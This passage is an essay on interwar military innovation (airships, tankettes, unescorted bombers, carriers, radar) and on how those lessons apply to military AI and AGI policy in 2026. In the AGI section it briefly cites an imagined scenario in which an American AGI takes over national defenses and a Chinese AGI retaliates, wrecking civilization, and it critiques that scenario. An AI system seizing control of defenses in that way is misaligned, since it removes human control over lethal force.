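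The losses in bad weather were the stronger evidence against buying more. *Akron* was in commission for 17 months and *Macon* for just under 20. If airships in a fleet of ten had lasted that long on average, the Navy would have had to replace six or seven a year. Nobody could be sure of that rate, because two airships are a small sample and *Los Angeles* flew from 1924 to 1932 without a fatal accident. But by the end of February 1935 the Navy had lost four of its five rigid airships and 105 men in peacetime, and it was right to stop buying them.

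### Tankettes

A tankette was a tracked vehicle about the size of a car, with a crew of two and usually a machine gun. The best known, the British Carden-Loyd Mark VI of 1928, weighed about a ton and a half. Vickers sold it, or the right to build it, to many countries. It was cheap enough for Depression budgets and simple enough for countries with little experience of building tanks. Armies could also use it to train drivers and mechanics.

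Italy developed the British Carden-Loyd tankette into the L3, a three-ton vehicle with armor no more than 14 millimeters thick and, in most versions, two machine guns fixed in the front of the hull. Poland built about 570 of its own TK-3 and TKS tankettes, which had even thinner armor. Tankettes made up most of Italy's tank force in June 1940 and most of Poland's armored vehicles in September 1939.

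The evidence against using tankettes as tanks was available early. In the First World War, German armor-piercing rifle bullets could penetrate the first British tanks, so Britain thickened the armor of later models. A day of firing tests in 1929 or 1930 would have shown that tankettes were no better protected than those first tanks. In December 1935, Ethiopian soldiers at Dembeguina Pass disabled several Italian tankettes by approaching from the sides, where the fixed guns could not reach them.

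In the Spanish Civil War, Italian L3 tankettes met Soviet T-26 tanks, which had a 45-millimeter gun in a rotating turret. A T-26 could destroy a tankette from a distance at which the tankette's machine guns were harmless. This happened in the first clashes of October 1936 and again at Guadalajara the following March. Italy still had few proper tanks to replace the L3 when it entered the Second World War in 1940. British armored cars and light tanks quickly destroyed an Italian column containing L3s near the Libyan frontier.

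Polish tankettes did somewhat better in 1939. They were small and easy to hide, which made them useful for scouting and against infantry without antitank guns. Poland had begun fitting some with 20-millimeter guns, and Polish accounts credit one commander, Roman Orlik, with knocking out several German tanks. But only about two dozen had the new gun when Germany invaded.

Buying a few dozen tankettes in 1930 was a reasonable hedge for a poor army, but continuing to rely on them as tanks after 1936 was a mistake. Britain made better use of the idea by developing it into the Universal Carrier, which moved machine guns, men and supplies for the infantry and was not meant to fight tanks.

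### Bombers without escorts

In the 1930s, American bomber officers taught that a tight formation of fast, heavily armed bombers could fly deep into enemy territory by day without fighter escort. Each bomber's guns would cover its neighbors, and the defenders would have too little time to intercept.

They had some evidence for this. The prototype of the B-17 bomber flew in 1935. Miller gives it a speed of 250 miles an hour, a ceiling of 30,000 feet and the ability to carry 5,000 pounds of bombs for 1,700 miles. The P-26, then the Army's newest fighter in service, was slightly slower. Without radar, fighters would often take off too late to catch such a plane. Many engineers also thought that a fighter with enough fuel to accompany bombers would be too heavy to fight well.

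But the bomber's advantage in speed was temporary. By the end of 1937, Britain and Germany both had fighters in service that were much faster than the B-17 prototype. In August of that year, Japanese naval bombers attacked Chinese cities without escort and suffered such heavy losses that the navy began sending fighters with them. Some fighters carried extra fuel in tanks that the pilot could drop before combat. This was a small war with different aircraft, but it tested whether bombers could do without escorts.

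The table shows several daylight raids on Germany. The 1939 figure leaves out two bombers that turned back, and escorts covered the last two raids for only part of the way.

| Raid | Bombers | Lost | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heligoland Bight, December 18, 1939 (British) | 22 | 12 | 55% |
| Augsburg, April 17, 1942 (British) | 12 | 7 | 58% |
| Wilhelmshaven, January 27, 1943 (American) | 91 | 3 | 3% |
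| Bremen, April 17, 1943 (American) | 115 | 16 | 14% |
| Schweinfurt and Regensburg, August 17, 1943 (American) | 376 | 60 | 16% |
| Schweinfurt, October 14, 1943 (American) | 291 | 60 | 21% |

The American bombers had more and heavier guns than the British ones, so the raid of 1939 did not settle whether they could defend themselves. The Wilhelmshaven raid even seemed to support the theory. But a bomber force has to fly repeated missions. If the loss rate on each mission is *r*, a crew's chance of surviving the 25 missions of an American tour is (1 − *r*)²⁵, which is 47 percent when *r* is 3 percent but only about 1 percent when *r* is 16 percent.

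A good peacetime test would have sent bombers against the fastest available fighters, given the fighters early warning, and used cameras in place of guns to estimate hits. The Air Corps could have done this by 1938 or 1939, after modern fighters appeared and while the Army's Signal Corps was developing radar. The test could not have established how heavy the losses over Schweinfurt would be, but it would probably have shown that fighters could catch the bombers and attack them repeatedly. That result would have justified starting work on drop tanks and long-range escorts several years earlier, without giving up the bombers. In 1944, American fighters with drop tanks escorted bombers to Berlin.

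### Flight-deck cruisers and turret fighters

The London treaty of 1930 let a navy put landing decks on up to a quarter of its cruiser tonnage. The US Navy's General Board soon studied a ship of about 10,000 tons with 6-inch guns in front, a short flight deck behind, and about two dozen planes. Moffett liked the idea because such ships would add flight decks without using up the carrier allowance. But a ship close enough to use its guns would expose its aircraft, fuel and flight deck to enemy shells.

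The Navy returned to the idea several times but never built such a ship, so the mistake, if it was one, wasted little more than designers' time. War games could test much of the concept, and the Newport games had already shown in the 1920s how easily a flight deck could be put out of action. Japan later spent more on a similar idea. In 1943 it replaced the rear guns of the battleships *Ise* and *Hyūga* with hangars and short flight decks, but neither ship ever launched planes in battle.

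The British Boulton Paul Defiant was a fighter with its guns in a rotating turret behind the pilot and none pointing forward. It was designed to fly beside enemy bombers and shoot into them. This made sense if German bombers came without escorts, as they would have to from Germany, because German fighters lacked the range. After the fall of France, German fighters could escort the bombers to Britain. On July 19, 1940, they shot down six Defiants from a formation of nine. The prototype had flown in August 1937, and a mock fight against a Hurricane soon afterward would have revealed the problem, but this would have been useful only if the RAF had been willing to consider that the bombers might have escorts.

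### Rosen's search for bad innovations

In *Winning the Next War*, Stephen Rosen says he searched extensively for American innovations that were clearly mistaken and found "no clear-cut cases." The mistakes he did find seemed to be "failures to innovate, rather than inappropriate innovations." Kuo (2021), in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, objects that nearly all theories of military change rest on cases that improved performance. Such theories may explain why a service changes, but they are of little use for judging whether the change will help.

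Part of the dispute is whether a harmful change can count as an innovation. Michael Horowitz and Shira Pindyck's definition, quoted in The World's *Unmaking modern strategy* (2022), allows this because it requires only that the change be designed to increase military power.

On that definition, the airship is still a weak counterexample to Rosen. The Navy never reorganized the fleet around it, and five airships in two decades look more like a long experiment than a new way of fighting. The unescorted bomber is a much stronger counterexample, because the Air Corps taught the doctrine, bought aircraft for it and sent crews to fight by it. Rosen devotes a chapter to American strategic bombing, but treats it as a case of wartime innovation. He could reply that the Air Corps' real mistake was not developing a long-range escort, which is a failure to innovate.

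Rosen's distinction could explain away every case, because almost any bad innovation lacks something that would have made it work. The British tank brigades of 1941, for example, could also count as a failure to develop combined arms. A better question is whether the force would have fought better if it had kept more of its old methods. Kuo's dissertation, *Military Magic*, looks for American examples after 1945, including the "pentomic" divisions that the Army designed for nuclear war and replaced within a few years.

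Leaving out failures also makes it hard to identify the causes of success. Suppose services back 100 new weapons, of which 20 work. Energetic senior officers champion 16 of the 20 successes and 64 of the 80 failures. A historian who studies only the successes finds that 80 percent had a champion and may conclude that champions matter. But the success rate is 20 percent both for weapons with a champion (16 of 80) and for those without one (4 of 20).

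Moffett is an example of this problem. He was a respected senior officer with a theory of how aircraft would help win a Pacific war, and he used the same bureau, budget and political skill to support both carriers and airships. Miller finds that he even put higher-ranking officers into airships to raise the branch's standing. Airship officers never gained enough senior posts to protect their branch, as Rosen could point out, but repeated crashes would make it hard for any branch's officers to reach those posts.

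A clearer difference is that the Navy could learn more from airplane accidents than from airship accidents. In 1932 the Bureau of Aeronautics recorded 458 airplane crashes, with 22 deaths. The Navy lost one small aircraft in each crash, and the bureau could fix the fault and continue. *Akron* was half of the Navy's modern airship force, and its loss killed more than three times as many people in one night as all those crashes combined. An expensive machine built only in ones and twos is harder to improve by trial and error, however able its sponsor is.

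When an organization fails after changing course, it can be hard to tell whether the change caused the failure. The World Economic Forum's *Why innovation isn't always enough* (2014) describes research on companies heading for bankruptcy, many of which had swung wildly between strategies. Reckless change may have ruined them, or they may have been trying anything because they were already in trouble. Kuo's theory of overstretched armies has the same problem, because an army with too few resources may fight badly whether or not it innovates.

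Which cases are selected also affects the reputation of skeptics. Naval Gazing (2025) observes that people remember the critics who called the battleship obsolete but have largely forgotten those who said in the 1960s that missiles had made all surface ships obsolete. The airship's opponents have also been largely forgotten. In 1932 the head of the Navy asked Admiral Frank Schofield, then commander of the US Fleet, how the airship *Akron* might have helped in a recent exercise. Schofield replied that the fleet needed "not more Akrons but more carriers." He was skeptical of airships partly because he wanted the money for carriers, which were also a new technology.

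## What separated sound judgment from costly conservatism

Between the wars, both skeptics and enthusiasts were sometimes right. Admiral Schofield had good reason to prefer carriers to airships. The Soviet commission that recommended breaking up the tank corps was wrong, although it had evidence of breakdowns and poor control. As Tuck notes, Posen thought neither innovation nor stability was good in itself. Tuck also cites Dietrich Dörner, whose study of failure linked better results to making fewer changes, asking "why" more often and testing hypotheses more rigorously. If Dörner is right, how a service reached its opinion matters more than whether the opinion was bold or cautious.

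### Six features and the cases on each side

Accounts of the successes usually credit some combination of six features. Each has at least one case in its favor and one against it.

| Feature | Case that supports it | Case that cuts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Protected home with its own budget and careers | The US Bureau of Aeronautics funded carrier aviation and helped aviators build careers | The RAF had its own ministry, budget and careers, and built its plans around long-range bombing |
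| Trials that could embarrass their sponsors | A failed radar exercise in 1937 exposed the problem of contradictory reports | An unfair exercise in 1934 discredited Lindsay's mixed British force |
| A specific operational problem | British fighters needed sixteen minutes' warning of fast bombers | The Royal Navy wanted aircraft to find the enemy fleet and correct gunfire, and looked little further |
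| Scientists inside operational planning | The Tizard Committee helped the RAF learn to direct fighters | Reeves solved *Langley*'s landing problem largely through practice at sea |
| Senior protection | Moffett shielded Reeves from officers who wanted him to stop | Moffett also protected the rigid airship |
| Resources to hedge | The US Navy could keep its battleships while it tested carriers | Germany settled on combined arms in the 1920s with little money and dummy tanks |

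A protected place in the organization, a senior patron and spare money mainly keep a project going, so they help bad ideas as much as good ones. Van Tol suggests that Moffett's twelve years in one post may have saved good ideas from cancellation after an early failure, but acknowledges that such long tenure has risks. One example is the airship program, which Moffett continued after *Shenandoah* broke up.

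A specific problem makes it easier to judge whether an idea works. Van Tol finds that many early uses of naval aircraft came from trying to solve tactical problems rather than from asking what a new machine might do. For example, when the Dardanelles were closed to British ships in 1915, aircraft attacked anchored enemy ships there with torpedoes. Murray observes that the US Army Air Corps, by contrast, developed its bombing ideas without a specific opponent in mind.

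But a service can define its problem too narrowly. The Royal Navy was so sure what it wanted from aircraft that, in van Tol's view, it had little room to question the plan. Planners who want aircraft to correct the battleships' gunfire have already assumed that battleships will do the sinking, whereas planners who want sixteen minutes' warning can use any method that provides it, including one nobody has invented yet.

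Scientists were useful mainly because of how they ran trials. The Tizard Committee could only make recommendations, and the RAF was free to reject them. According to Cortes, Tizard and his colleagues at Biggin Hill compared repeated attempts at each step to find the most efficient method. Having a scientist on the committee did not guarantee good advice, since Lindemann used his seat there to promote aerial mines.

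Repetition is also the main difference between Biggin Hill and the exercise that ruined Lindsay's reputation. His mixed force failed once, and the army could not tell whether the idea was bad or that week's circumstances were to blame. Repeated trials require an organization to tolerate accidents and embarrassment. Van Tol writes that Moffett deliberately accepted heavy peacetime damage to aircraft, and that the German air force and the Japanese navy were similarly tolerant in the 1930s. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Incubate Innovation* describes a culture at the Bureau of Aeronautics in which officers could fail as long as they learned from it.

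A well-run trial is wasted if its sponsors can explain away the result. Kuo points out that bad results are easy to dismiss in peacetime, because exercises are artificial and a prototype never fully represents the finished force. Admiral King made this kind of objection when *Macon* did badly in exercises, and he had a reasonable case. A service can limit the problem by deciding before the exercise which results would change its plans. Kuo also defends the officers who resist change, since their criticism helps separate good ideas from ideas that are merely new.

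### Different results from the same organization

Comparisons within one organization are especially useful because its traditions and leaders stay roughly the same. The RAF paid for radar research in 1935, but it consistently opposed putting more aircraft on carriers. An airman quoted by The Strategy Bridge said that belief in the offensive had "religious force, with Bomber Command as the priesthood." That belief helps explain why the RAF neglected naval aviation, but we would also expect it to have made the RAF neglect radar.

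The RAF probably treated radar and carrier aircraft differently because of who would suffer from a delay. The public would blame the RAF if German bombers reached London, but the navy would lose ships if the fleet had poor aircraft. Radar research was also cheap, while every carrier aircraft came out of the budget for the RAF's own squadrons. The German navy had a similar incentive when it hid its Freya radar from the Luftwaffe, which would have to defend the cities. This suggests that the service that suffers from a delay should control the money, although that doesn't guarantee it will act in time. The French army was late even though it controlled its own tanks and had the most to lose from a German breakthrough.

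Incentives explain Moffett's record less well, since he wanted both carriers and airships to succeed. One difference is that war games and the General Board repeatedly tested the Navy's ideas about carriers, whereas Moffett got more airships than the board had recommended. A senior patron seems most useful when he can protect the people running a trial but can't overrule its result.

The Royal Navy's later record is a reason not to rank organizations permanently. After 1945 it was first to develop the angled flight deck, the steam catapult and the optical landing aid, which let carriers operate jets. Hone and colleagues describe how the US Navy then adopted all three. By that time the Royal Navy had regained control of its aviation, which fits the argument that a new capability needs a protected place within an organization. But it had also fought a long war and worked closely with the Americans,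 so regaining control may not have been the main cause of its success.

### How the theories did

The theories of peacetime change can be scored by the cases they explain best and worst.

| Theory | Explains best | Explains worst |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian intervention (Posen) | Britain's shift from bombers to fighters in 1937–38 | American carrier development in the 1920s, without an urgent threat |
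| Change from within (Rosen) | American carriers and the careers of naval aviators | The unescorted bomber, which had respected supporters and still failed |
| Service culture (Kier) | The French change to defensive plans in 1929 | The RAF's support for radar despite its belief in bombing |
| Rivalry between services (Coté) | The US Navy's response to Billy Mitchell's campaign | The German navy's secrecy about radar |
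| Capacity to adopt (Horowitz) | The small number of navies that mastered carriers | The RAF, a young service that was still rigid about bombing |
| Harmful innovation (Kuo) | British armored brigades in the desert | Sound German tank doctrine from an army that was also overstretched |

Rosen's theory best explains how a lasting change took hold inside a service. Posen's better explains spending and timing, since governments bought far more fighters and carriers once they were frightened. Rivalry between services sped up change when a service could respond with its own equipment, as the US Navy did, and blocked change when one service depended on another. None of these theories predicts whether a change will turn out well.

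Kuo addresses that question, and his best evidence comes from the later desert battles. In 1942 the British gradually returned to the methods of 1918, with infantry and artillery working together and tanks in support. Kuo explains that General Bernard Montgomery had his troops rehearse the attack before the Second Battle of El Alamein that October. Montgomery predicted that the battle would last 10 to 12 days and told the medical services to prepare for 13,000 casualties. It lasted 12 days, and there were 13,110 casualties. Kuo accepts that the outcome of a battle has many causes, but the forecast was unusually accurate, and it came from an army that finally understood what its methods could do.

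Kuo also uses Germany to argue that a shortage of money alone can't explain bad doctrine. The Germans had far less experience with tanks than the British, and by August 1939 British factories were building more tanks each month. Kier describes a British officer corps that valued drill and ceremony over technical skill, but Kuo finds that every head of the army between the wars accepted mechanization and that officers mostly argued about its pace.

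Kuo's account of the cause is still doubtful. He argues that desperate officers rush into radical change, but the British army waited six years between its first mechanized force and its permanent Tank Brigade. He also describes his German comparison as a demonstration of the theory rather than a direct test.

### When to pay for a trial

Rosen treats new technology as a problem of managing uncertainty, with prototypes, hedges and delayed purchases. A simple rule can help with the first of these decisions. A service should fund a trial when

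*p* × *L* × *a* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the technology matures before the next war, *L* is the loss from being late, *a* is the share of that loss the trial would prevent, and *c* is the trial's cost.

Suppose that for a hypothetical program *p* is 10 percent, *L* is £1,000 million, *a* is 20 percent and *c* is £5 million. The trial's expected benefit is £20 million, four times its cost. The trial would be worth funding at any *p* above 2.5 percent, so an officer who is 90 percent sure that the technology will fail should still fund it.

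The same officer should not scrap existing forces to make room for the technology. Suppose that full conversion would avert 90 percent of the loss instead of 20 percent. It costs £50 million, and if the technology does not mature, the missing older forces cost the country another £600 million. Conversion is better than the trial alone only when

*p* × 1,000 × (0.9 − 0.2) > 50 + (1 − *p*) × 600

| Choice | Expected benefit when *p* is 10% | Expected cost when *p* is 10% | Worthwhile when *p* is above |
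|---|---|---|---|
| Run the trial | £20 million | £5 million | 2.5% |
| Convert the whole force, compared with the trial alone | £70 million | £590 million | 50% |

The threshold for conversion is higher still if the older forces remain useful alongside the new ones. By 1941 the tank had matured, but Britain's tank brigades still needed infantry and artillery. If losing the older forces would cost £200 million even when the technology works, the threshold rises from 50 to 59 percent.

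Trials also change *p*, by the same arithmetic as the reports of Japan's torpedo. Suppose *p* starts at 10 percent, and a trial succeeds 80 percent of the time if the technology will mature and 20 percent of the time if it won't. One success justifies more spending but not conversion, while a second raises *p* to 64 percent, enough to pass both thresholds. If the first trial fails instead, *p* falls to 2.7 percent, and another £5 million trial is still barely worthwhile. After two failures *p* is about 0.7 percent, and the service should stop. These figures assume that the trials are independent. Two tank exercises that both leave out minefields are not, and together they provide closer to one trial's worth of evidence than two.

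The rule is easy to abuse because nobody can measure *L*. An advocate who exaggerates *L* tenfold lowers the threshold for the trial from 2.5 to 0.25 percent, which makes almost any proposal look worthwhile. A service can partly avoid this by comparing proposals for solving the same problem. If airships and flying boats are both meant to find the Japanese fleet, *L* is the same for both, and the better trial is the one with the higher *p* × *a* / *c*.

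The share of the loss that a trial can avert, *a*, also depends on what happens after the trial. Britain began its tank trials in 1927, but they could avert only part of the loss because the government put off expanding the army until 1939. Radar fits the rule much better because the government paid for it in stages and still had time to build the stations.

### Distributed learning and central control

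*Learning to Fly* (Lewis, 2026) offers a simpler explanation than the six features. Lewis, a retired US Navy vice admiral, compares how the US Army, the US Navy and Britain handled aviation, and concludes that distributed learning did better than central control. In the US Army, knowledge about air power stayed within a small group of advocates. The RAF learned a lot about its own work but heard too little from the Royal Navy. The US Navy spread its learning among pilots, deck crews, engineers and commanders, so it did not depend on a few people staying in their jobs.

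This describes British naval aviation well, since the people who fought at sea did not control the design of their aircraft. But the U.S. Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics, which controlled naval aircraft, was also a central authority. Lewis concedes that the Navy combined central coordination with distributed learning, and calls this balance the main lesson. That is more plausible than a simple preference for distribution, but almost any success can be described afterward as a good balance.

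Lewis also leaves out Fighter Command, the strongest counterexample to his argument. The RAF was his main example of harmful centralization, yet it built the best air defense system in the world. That system depended on a single shared picture of each raid, which Germany's more distributed defenses lacked.

The British Army is another difficult case. If Megargee is right about its regiments, the army was highly decentralized, but the regiments learned little from one another. Kuo thinks such accounts exaggerate the regiments' independence, since the army had long used compulsory training and promotion exams to reduce it.

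The US Navy's own experience in 1942 is also a problem for Lewis's argument. Jones finds that individual admirals did most of the early learning from the carrier battles, through memos and critiques, and that the Navy had no good way to spread their lessons. The common doctrine of 1943 helped solve this. The cases better fit the narrower claim that many people should be free to try things, but that someone at the center has to collect the results and make sure everyone hears about them.

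### Few cases, closely linked

The three services Lewis compares had different enemies, budgets and missions as well as different ways of organizing learning, so interwar aviation was not the "natural experiment" he calls it in the slides for his paper. The services also affected one another. Mitchell's campaign from inside the Army pushed the Navy to prove what its aircraft could do, so the Navy's success depended partly on events in the Army.

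The wider comparison has the same problem. Six features that are each present or absent can combine in 64 ways, but the interwar record has only about a dozen major cases of tanks, carriers, radar, airships and bombers, so many different explanations will fit them all. The cases are also not independent, because German and Soviet officers studied British tank trials and trained together at Kama. The British and American navies were more separate, and hid their technical advances from each other until the winter of 1940–41 (Hone et al.).

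Hindsight also affects how historians identify the features. Someone who knows that carriers succeeded will readily find a wise patron and an honest trial in their history, and may describe the same behavior in the airship program as stubbornness. In a fairer test, people would score each program from documents written before 1939, with the weapon's name removed.

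## How the interwar lessons are applied to AGI

Defense writers mostly apply interwar lessons to military AI such as the drones, image recognition and planning software that armed forces already use or expect to buy soon. Those who write about AGI tend to draw on other historical cases, often nuclear weapons. Anyone who wants interwar lessons for AGI therefore has to start largely from arguments about less capable systems.

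### The carrier analogy

In *How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation* (2023), Owen Daniels, a researcher at Georgetown University, draws three lessons from the US Navy. The Navy had a specific enemy and theater in mind, so it could test aircraft against realistic problems. Admiral Moffett was skilled at bureaucratic politics and gave aviators a route to command. The Navy was also lucky, both in its leaders and at Midway. Daniels recommends that the Pentagon plan its AI experiments around a war with China, and he warns that war games will mislead if their designers assume AI always works as intended.

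Daniels makes no claim about AGI. Of his lessons, the one about realistic experiments is the best supported. His contrast between the United States and Japan is weaker. He thinks the Japanese naval hierarchy missed the carrier's value, and he counts 90 American carriers built in 1942 and 1943 against seven Japanese. But Japan combined its carriers into a single striking force before the United States did, and the gap in production had more to do with industrial capacity than with judgment. He also leaves out airships, which had the same skilled patron as carriers, Moffett.

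### The case that defense is moving too slowly

Richard Danzig, Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, thinks the Defense Department knows AI is important but has not acted accordingly. In a July 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he said officials put off change either by spending everything on immediate readiness or by waiting for a future technology that will solve the whole problem. In the 1990s, when he wanted to vaccinate some troops against anthrax, members of the Joint Staff preferred to wait for a vaccine against every biological threat. Danzig thinks some officials now use AGI as the same kind of excuse. He doubts that AGI will arrive all at once, and expects AI to improve quickly at some tasks and slowly at others.

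The main example is cybersecurity. A country that gets a powerful new model first can repair its own software before rivals attack it, and perhaps plant backdoors in theirs. The advantage disappears once rivals have similar models, so a delay of months could matter.

Danzig's explanation for the delay overlaps with the theories of Posen and Rosen. He argues that each service favors its own domain, and because no service specializes in cyber operations, the field gets too little money and the people in it get too few promotions. The services also have no competitors that could replace them, whereas companies that fail to adapt go out of business. He wants civilian leaders to ally with senior officers who favor change, and to choose three- and four-star officers who understand the technology. He thinks Congress can speed up or slow down this process but cannot steer it.

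Teddy Collins, a former White House official who co-hosted the interview, had more often seen a different problem. Defense officials would agree that AI was very important, then suggest using it to speed up one existing process by 30 percent over 18 months. Posen would expect them to fit a new technology into existing practice, although the German army's success with tanks shows that doing so isn't always a mistake.

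Danzig and Collins rely mainly on their own experience, but other practitioners share their diagnosis. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 specialists between April and July 2026. Of these, 87 percent were current or former US government employees, and 63 percent expected AGI-like systems by 2032. Respondents thought the main limits on military AI were staff knowledge, data systems and slow purchasing, rather than the technology. The sample was not typical of the armed forces, since 93 percent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The survey was also supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI.

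Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, does write about AGI. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, he argues that if intelligence becomes abundant, the shortage will move to laboratories, test ranges, factories and the networks that bring back data from combat. Suppose a weapon takes ten years to develop, and a share *f* of that time goes on thinking and design. If AGI does this part *s* times faster, development takes

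10 × (1 − *f* + *f* / *s*) years

With *f* at 40 percent and *s* at 100, the total is still about six years. Halving the time for physical work as well would cut it to three. Lavelle suggests that AGI could shorten military innovation from decades to weeks, but factories and test ranges would also have to finish their work in weeks.

Britain's rearmament supports Lavelle's concern, because in the late 1930s the money arrived before the skilled workers and machine tools. Test ranges and flexible factories are a good hedge, since they would be useful even if AGI came late. His advice to build up drone production before the software is ready is riskier, as the Soviet tank program showed. He partly addresses this risk by recommending cheap weapons with short lives and factories that can switch designs quickly.

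Zweibelson (2026) goes much further in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Marine Corps University Press). He expects AGI within a decade and thinks no existing strategic framework can contain it. If an AI could write one doctoral dissertation in a month, he reasons, its owner could run 1,000 copies to produce 1,000 dissertations in that time and use the findings to improve the next version. He borrows a comparison of today's AI to the atomic bomb and AGI to the hydrogen bomb. If he is right, an armed force that falls behind may not have the time to recover that the US Navy had in 1942.

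Zweibelson's evidence is mostly about how fast AI is improving. He cites a 2014 survey in which 41 percent of experts said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and describes how later systems kept passing supposed barriers. This is a good reason to plan for the possibility of AGI, but it is weak evidence about what AGI would do in a war. He bases his claims about war on an imagined future in which an American AGI takes over the country's defenses in 2030 and a Chinese AGI responds within twelve hours, wrecking civilization. The disaster comes from giving AGI too much control, so the scenario supports urgent preparation but not rapid adoption. He also defines AGI as far exceeding people in every relevant field, which is a higher bar than matching skilled people.

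### The case for caution

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that AI's success in business is a poor guide to its success in war. He divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Machine learning makes prediction easier. It can estimate the chance of rain, for example, but deciding whether to carry an umbrella also takes a judgment about how much one minds getting wet. Easier prediction makes good data and judgment more valuable, and companies get both from stable institutions, such as common technical standards, enforceable agreements and settled goals. In war, the enemy falsifies data, major campaigns are too rare to provide much training data, and people on the same side disagree about what they are trying to achieve.

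Lindsay then reviews eight conditions that an economist and a computer scientist say suit machine learning, including large data sets, clear feedback, a task that changes slowly and no long chains of reasoning. He finds that only one, tolerance for error, seems easier to meet in war, and not in nuclear operations. The condition about slow change is especially awkward for enthusiasts, because if AI speeds up warfare, systems trained on earlier fighting will go out of date sooner.

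His historical case is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defense program of the 1980s. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he thought nobody could make the software reliable. The software would have to distinguish warheads from decoys whose features the enemy could change on the day of the attack, and nobody could test it realistically beforehand. Programmers often fix military software in the field, but this war would last only 30 to 90 minutes. By contrast, Britain could accept imperfect radar stations in the 1930s because its engineers had time to correct the faults.

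Recent fighting shows that AI can do a narrow task well in war. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Shashank Joshi, defense editor of *The Economist*, reports that average Ukrainian drone pilots hit their targets about 15 to 20 percent of the time, and elite pilots up to 70 or 75 percent. With drones that guide themselves over the last stretch, pilots with as little as 30 minutes of training hit more than 80 percent of the time. Raising the hit rate from 20 to 80 percent cuts the average number of drones needed per hit from five to 1.25. These results fit Lindsay's argument fairly well, because the task is well defined and pilots quickly learn whether they hit. They are much weaker evidence for trusting AI with strategy.

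Lindsay's argument applies less well to AGI, which he dismissed in 2023 as "still just science fiction". General-purpose models now carry out long software and research tasks, so the condition about chains of reasoning rules out much less than it did. An AGI would lack data about the next war, as human commanders do, but it could still plan as well as a skilled staff officer.

Michael Horowitz, who had served in the Defense Department under President Biden, took part in the same ChinaTalk interview. His theory of how innovations spread emphasizes money and organizational capital. He compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a stealth bomber. Technologies like electricity affect military power directly, through new equipment, and indirectly, through economic growth. He doubts that AGI will arrive at one recognizable moment, and says the history of military innovation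 contradicts the assumption that a technical breakthrough is the same as government adoption.

Horowitz applies the interwar lessons to the fear that China might attack the United States to stop it from reaching AGI first. Such an attack makes sense only if AGI is a definite point that a country reaches, reaching it second is worthless, and the attacker knows what to hit and when. He thinks leaders who doubted any of these conditions would rather try to catch up than start a war with a nuclear power.

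Horowitz still worries that American companies will lead in AI while the government is slow to use it, and that China will reach the same capabilities later but adopt them faster. He and Danzig therefore agree on most practical questions, since both want existing AI used sooner, without waiting for AGI. They disagree mainly with Zweibelson, over whether AI capabilities will jump suddenly or keep growing in stages. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* argues that nobody can know AI's path with certainty, so policymakers should compare competing strategies, an approach closer to the interwar idea of a hedge.

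### Budgets and careers in 2026

The Pentagon is trying to give drones a protected organization of their own, as naval aircraft had in the Bureau of Aeronautics. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The command is to have "service-like authorities", and the services will create new career paths for its specialists. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) describes an earlier memo in which Hegseth created a single manager for unmanned systems.

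The new command does not exist yet. A November 30 memo, described in Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), calls for instructions to the services on robotics careers by December 4, talks with Congress about the command's powers by December 31, and a nominee for commander by January 7. The command is due to begin operating by October 1, 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary law, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has.

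New career fields address one of Danzig's complaints, that officers spend two or three years at US Cyber Command and then return to their main careers. But if it takes 25 years to reach the top ranks, someone who enters the field in 2027 will not reach them until about 2052. Until then, the command will need senior officers who transfer in from other fields, as American naval aviation did.

A joint command could also repeat Britain's mistake of putting naval aircraft under a service that would not depend on them. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will set up its own component under the command. This may help if those components have a real say over design and money.

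Reuters' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) describes the plan as part of a shift from costly conventional weapons to cheaper autonomous ones. Kuo's warning about harmful innovation would apply if the Pentagon cut older forces before trials showed that drones could replace them. Hegseth's historical example, the English longbow at Agincourt in 1415, is not much help with that decision because, as Vincent points out, France eventually won the war.

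### Testing general-purpose AI

Drone units can learn from the fighting in Ukraine, but realistic trials of general-purpose models are much harder to find. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Pentagon division that oversees the safe and effective use of AI. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the division had filled three of its ten authorized posts in February 2026. Twenty-nine of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April, and the council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Daniels told Oliverio that responsible AI should be considered the same as "operationally effective AI", because good testing teaches operators what a system can and cannot do.

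The government has also sought earlier access to the most capable models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let officials examine them up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement but argues that the government has created one in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

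Early access gives officials time for a trial, but they still need people who can run one. Respondents to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues agreed that the government lacks independent capacity to test AI. Officials would also have to decide in advance which results would change their plans.

The clearest exercise about AGI itself comes from outside government. In RAND's ongoing Day After AGI series, participants act as a committee of the National Security Council and recommend a response to an AI crisis or breakthrough. Like the Newport war games, the series lets people practice with a technology they do not yet have. The Newport staff could correct their rules using reports from *Langley*, but RAND has no working AGI to check its assumptions against. Its exercises are therefore better at revealing confusion about who makes decisions than at predicting what AGI can do.

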